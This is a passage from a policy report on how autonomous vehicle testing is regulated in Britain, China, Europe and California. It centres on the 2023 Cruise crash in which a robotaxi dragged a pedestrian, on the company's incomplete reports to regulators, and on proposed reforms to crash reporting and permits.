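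It also requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The government consulted on draft principles from June to September 2026.

The hard part is deciding whether the "careful and competent driver" standard applies to a vehicle's overall record or to each thing it does. Waymo's cars would meet the standard on their overall record, because they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They would fail it on individual actions, because a careful and competent driver would not repeatedly enter closed freeway lanes. An assessor needs the overall record to judge how much harm the vehicles cause, and the individual failures to identify what could go wrong next.

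### China and Europe

China leaves most decisions about road tests to its cities and provinces, within national rules issued in 2021. A company tests on a closed site, then on approved public roads, and can then apply to carry passengers or goods in a "demonstration". Before that last step, the 2021 rules required 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) of testing without a traffic violation or a crash for which the test vehicle was responsible. That distance is far shorter than California's 50,000 miles, but the company had to drive it on the roads it would use for the demonstration.

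Local authorities issue permits. Volkswagen, for example, obtained its Level 3 permit in October 2026 in Hefei, an eastern city where it has a large development centre. City officials know their own roads, and can allow tests on a few streets first and add more later. They may also want the jobs and investment a carmaker brings, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

Each European Union country sets its own rules for testing prototypes, while the EU's common rules mostly apply to finished vehicles. Under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before a manufacturer can sell it, and the regulation initially limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, examines its safety evidence and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must then report safety problems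 that arise in service. National or local authorities still decide where the vehicle may operate.

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries began with Level 3 driving on motorways. Its Regulation 157 has covered this at speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023. In January 2026, one of the forum's specialist groups approved draft rules for automated driving in general. These would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, and to monitor their vehicles after sale.

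In these audits, the authority reviews documents and also tests the vehicle. But the audits come late, because the manufacturer may not need an audited safety case until it wants to sell something. During road tests, a pedestrian near a prototype in Munich or Paris depends on the national test permit for protection.

### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission from both California regulators to run a paid driverless service in San Francisco. City officials had objected that its cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the final approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

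On the evening of 2 October, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The light turned green, and a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5 to 13 mph while she was still in its lane. She reached the next lane and stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

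The woman entered the car's lane about 0.8 seconds before it reached her. The car would have avoided her if it had braked at that instant, but it sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

A twentieth of a second later, the car drove off again. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, while one of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body and the software treated the slip as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

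Cruise stressed that the Nissan had caused the crash, and some of its staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. That may excuse the first collision but not the dragging, because according to Cruise's own engineering report, an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first collision.

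### What Cruise told the authorities

A contractor's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and saw it pulling over, but Cruise initially recorded the crash as minor. At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's crisis team received a message stating clearly that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met officials later that day.

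| Authority | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When it gave a full account |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco officials | The full video, and a discussion of the dragging | 3 October |
| NHTSA | A meeting that did not cover the dragging, the full video afterwards, and a written report that left it out | 2 November, in its third written report |
| California DMV | Only the first part of the video, according to the DMV | Between 13 and 16 October |

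Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. At the NHTSA meeting, technical problems kept the footage of the dragging from playing, and nobody from Cruise described it. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day report, even though NHTSA had the video by then.

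The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found that the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding any video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, but soon paused driverless operation in other states and then recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

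In 2024 California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500. According to CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million and required a plan for better crash reporting. Cruise also admitted giving NHTSA a false report. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, filed annual reports and set up a safety compliance programme.

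In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise's fines totaled only about $2.1 million. Losing its permits and officials' trust harmed the company far more, and Koopman considers its failure to disclose the dragging, rather than the crash itself, the main reason it had to shut down its service.

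### How far officials can rely on company reports

The Cruise case is strong evidence against relying on a company's written account. Two successive reports left out the worst part of the crash, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. It also shows that officials can have the evidence without using it. San Francisco and NHTSA both had the full video within a day, but the DMV let the driverless fleet keep running for three more weeks.

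California's new rules fix only some of this. Companies must now send the DMV their complete federal crash report, but in this case the federal report was false, so the DMV would have received a second account with the same omission. Each test car must store its sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, which would not have captured the dragging because it began nearly two seconds after the collision. The DMV can demand more video, but only if it knows there is something to ask for.

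A better rule would require the company to send every authority the same unedited recording after any crash that injures someone. The recording would start 30 seconds before the impact and end when the emergency services take charge of the vehicle. The company could still explain what happened, and officials could check its explanation against the recording.

### Would outside checks have worked better?

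An independent assessor might have found the fault before the crash. Cruise's engineers thought the scenario far-fetched, but an outsider could have asked what the car does after hitting something it cannot identify. An assessor would have been less useful after the crash, when the problem was the information Cruise left out. Assessors who review a safety case once a year also cannot check every software update. The DMV's option to consult experts is a start, but it would be stronger if the DMV always chose the assessor and the company only paid the bill.

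Independent investigators would have helped more with the aftermath. Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from a law firm and an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The law firm did not interview DMV staff, and the published engineering report has large sections blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both firms' reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The NTSB can investigate such crashes, as it did in Tempe, but it investigates only some of them and cannot order companies to make changes. Britain's planned inspectors could fill this gap if they have direct access to vehicle data and publish their findings.

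Open data lets outsiders look for patterns that officials have missed, but only if it includes mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California's records for the year to 19 November. Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet, and the total includes crashes that other drivers caused, so the count alone doesn't show that its vehicles are less safe than its competitors'. California's monthly mileage reports should allow fairer comparisons. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reports essential to NHTSA's work. The federal order that requires them would be much more useful if it also required mileage.

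Whether to require a city's consent is harder to judge. San Francisco's officials had seen Cruise's cars interfere with emergency crews, and had warned about the company before the state approved its expansion. They would probably have kept the fleet smaller. But they had no special knowledge of what the software did after a collision, and a city could also use a veto to protect taxi drivers from competition or please residents who dislike the cars. Differing local rules would also make it hard to test a route between two cities. A reasonable compromise is to let cities set conditions on hours, streets and fleet size if they can give a safety reason, and to allow appeals to the state.

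Automatic suspension would remove the temptation to give a well-known company one more chance. China's 2021 rules took this approach, requiring authorities to end a test if the test vehicle was mainly to blame for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. But the trigger has to suit the size of the fleet. Waymo's cars are in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would have three or four injury crashes every week, many of them caused by other drivers, so a rule that suspended it after any injury would keep it off the road permanently. Ten test cars with the same rate would have about a 3% chance of an injury crash in a combined 50,000 miles, and stopping them to investigate would cause little disruption.

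For large fleets, two narrower triggers make more sense. If a dangerous fault returns after a company has declared it fixed, the company should be barred from driving in the conditions where the fault occurs until an outside expert has checked the next fix. This would have taken Waymo's driverless cars off routes with closed lanes after the first repeat, without waiting for the DMV to decide that the hazard was imminent. A company that leaves a serious fact out of a crash report should lose its driverless permit until officials have checked its other reports. Some companies might respond by hiding more, so this second trigger works only if officials receive the raw recording.

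### How these checks compare with the FAA's

The FAA's strictest checks before a test are more direct than California's. Under its 2013 and 2017 procedures for unmanned aircraft, staff would question the company, visit the site and expect to watch a flight. California's DMV can issue a testing permit based on documents, and its rules do not require staff to inspect the car or ride in it. A day of tests on a closed course, with a few planted faults and a dummy pedestrian, would let officials see how the car responds, which they cannot do from a written safety case.

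The FAA is much less strict with amateur aircraft builders. It lets them choose their own test areas and may accept a pilot's signature as proof that an aircraft is controllable. It can be this lenient because the pilot is on board and few people are underneath. Neither safeguard applies to a driverless car in San Francisco, so there is a good case for checking it more thoroughly than a home-built aeroplane.

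American rules for aircraft and automated vehicles differ even more when a company wants to sell its product. The FAA must find that a new airliner meets its requirements, and its own pilots fly some of the tests. Europe approves automated vehicles in a fairly similar way. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and California's deployment permit is the closest equivalent to an outside finding that the automated driving system is safe.

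California could most usefully copy the FAA's practice of sending an aircraft back to its first test phase after a major change. The DMV could add safety-relevant software to its list of changes that need approval. Requiring 25,000 supervised miles for every update would be excessive, because companies release updates often and some fix dangerous faults. The DMV could instead ask for an analysis of which situations the update might affect, closed-course results for those situations, and a limit on how many cars run it in the first week.
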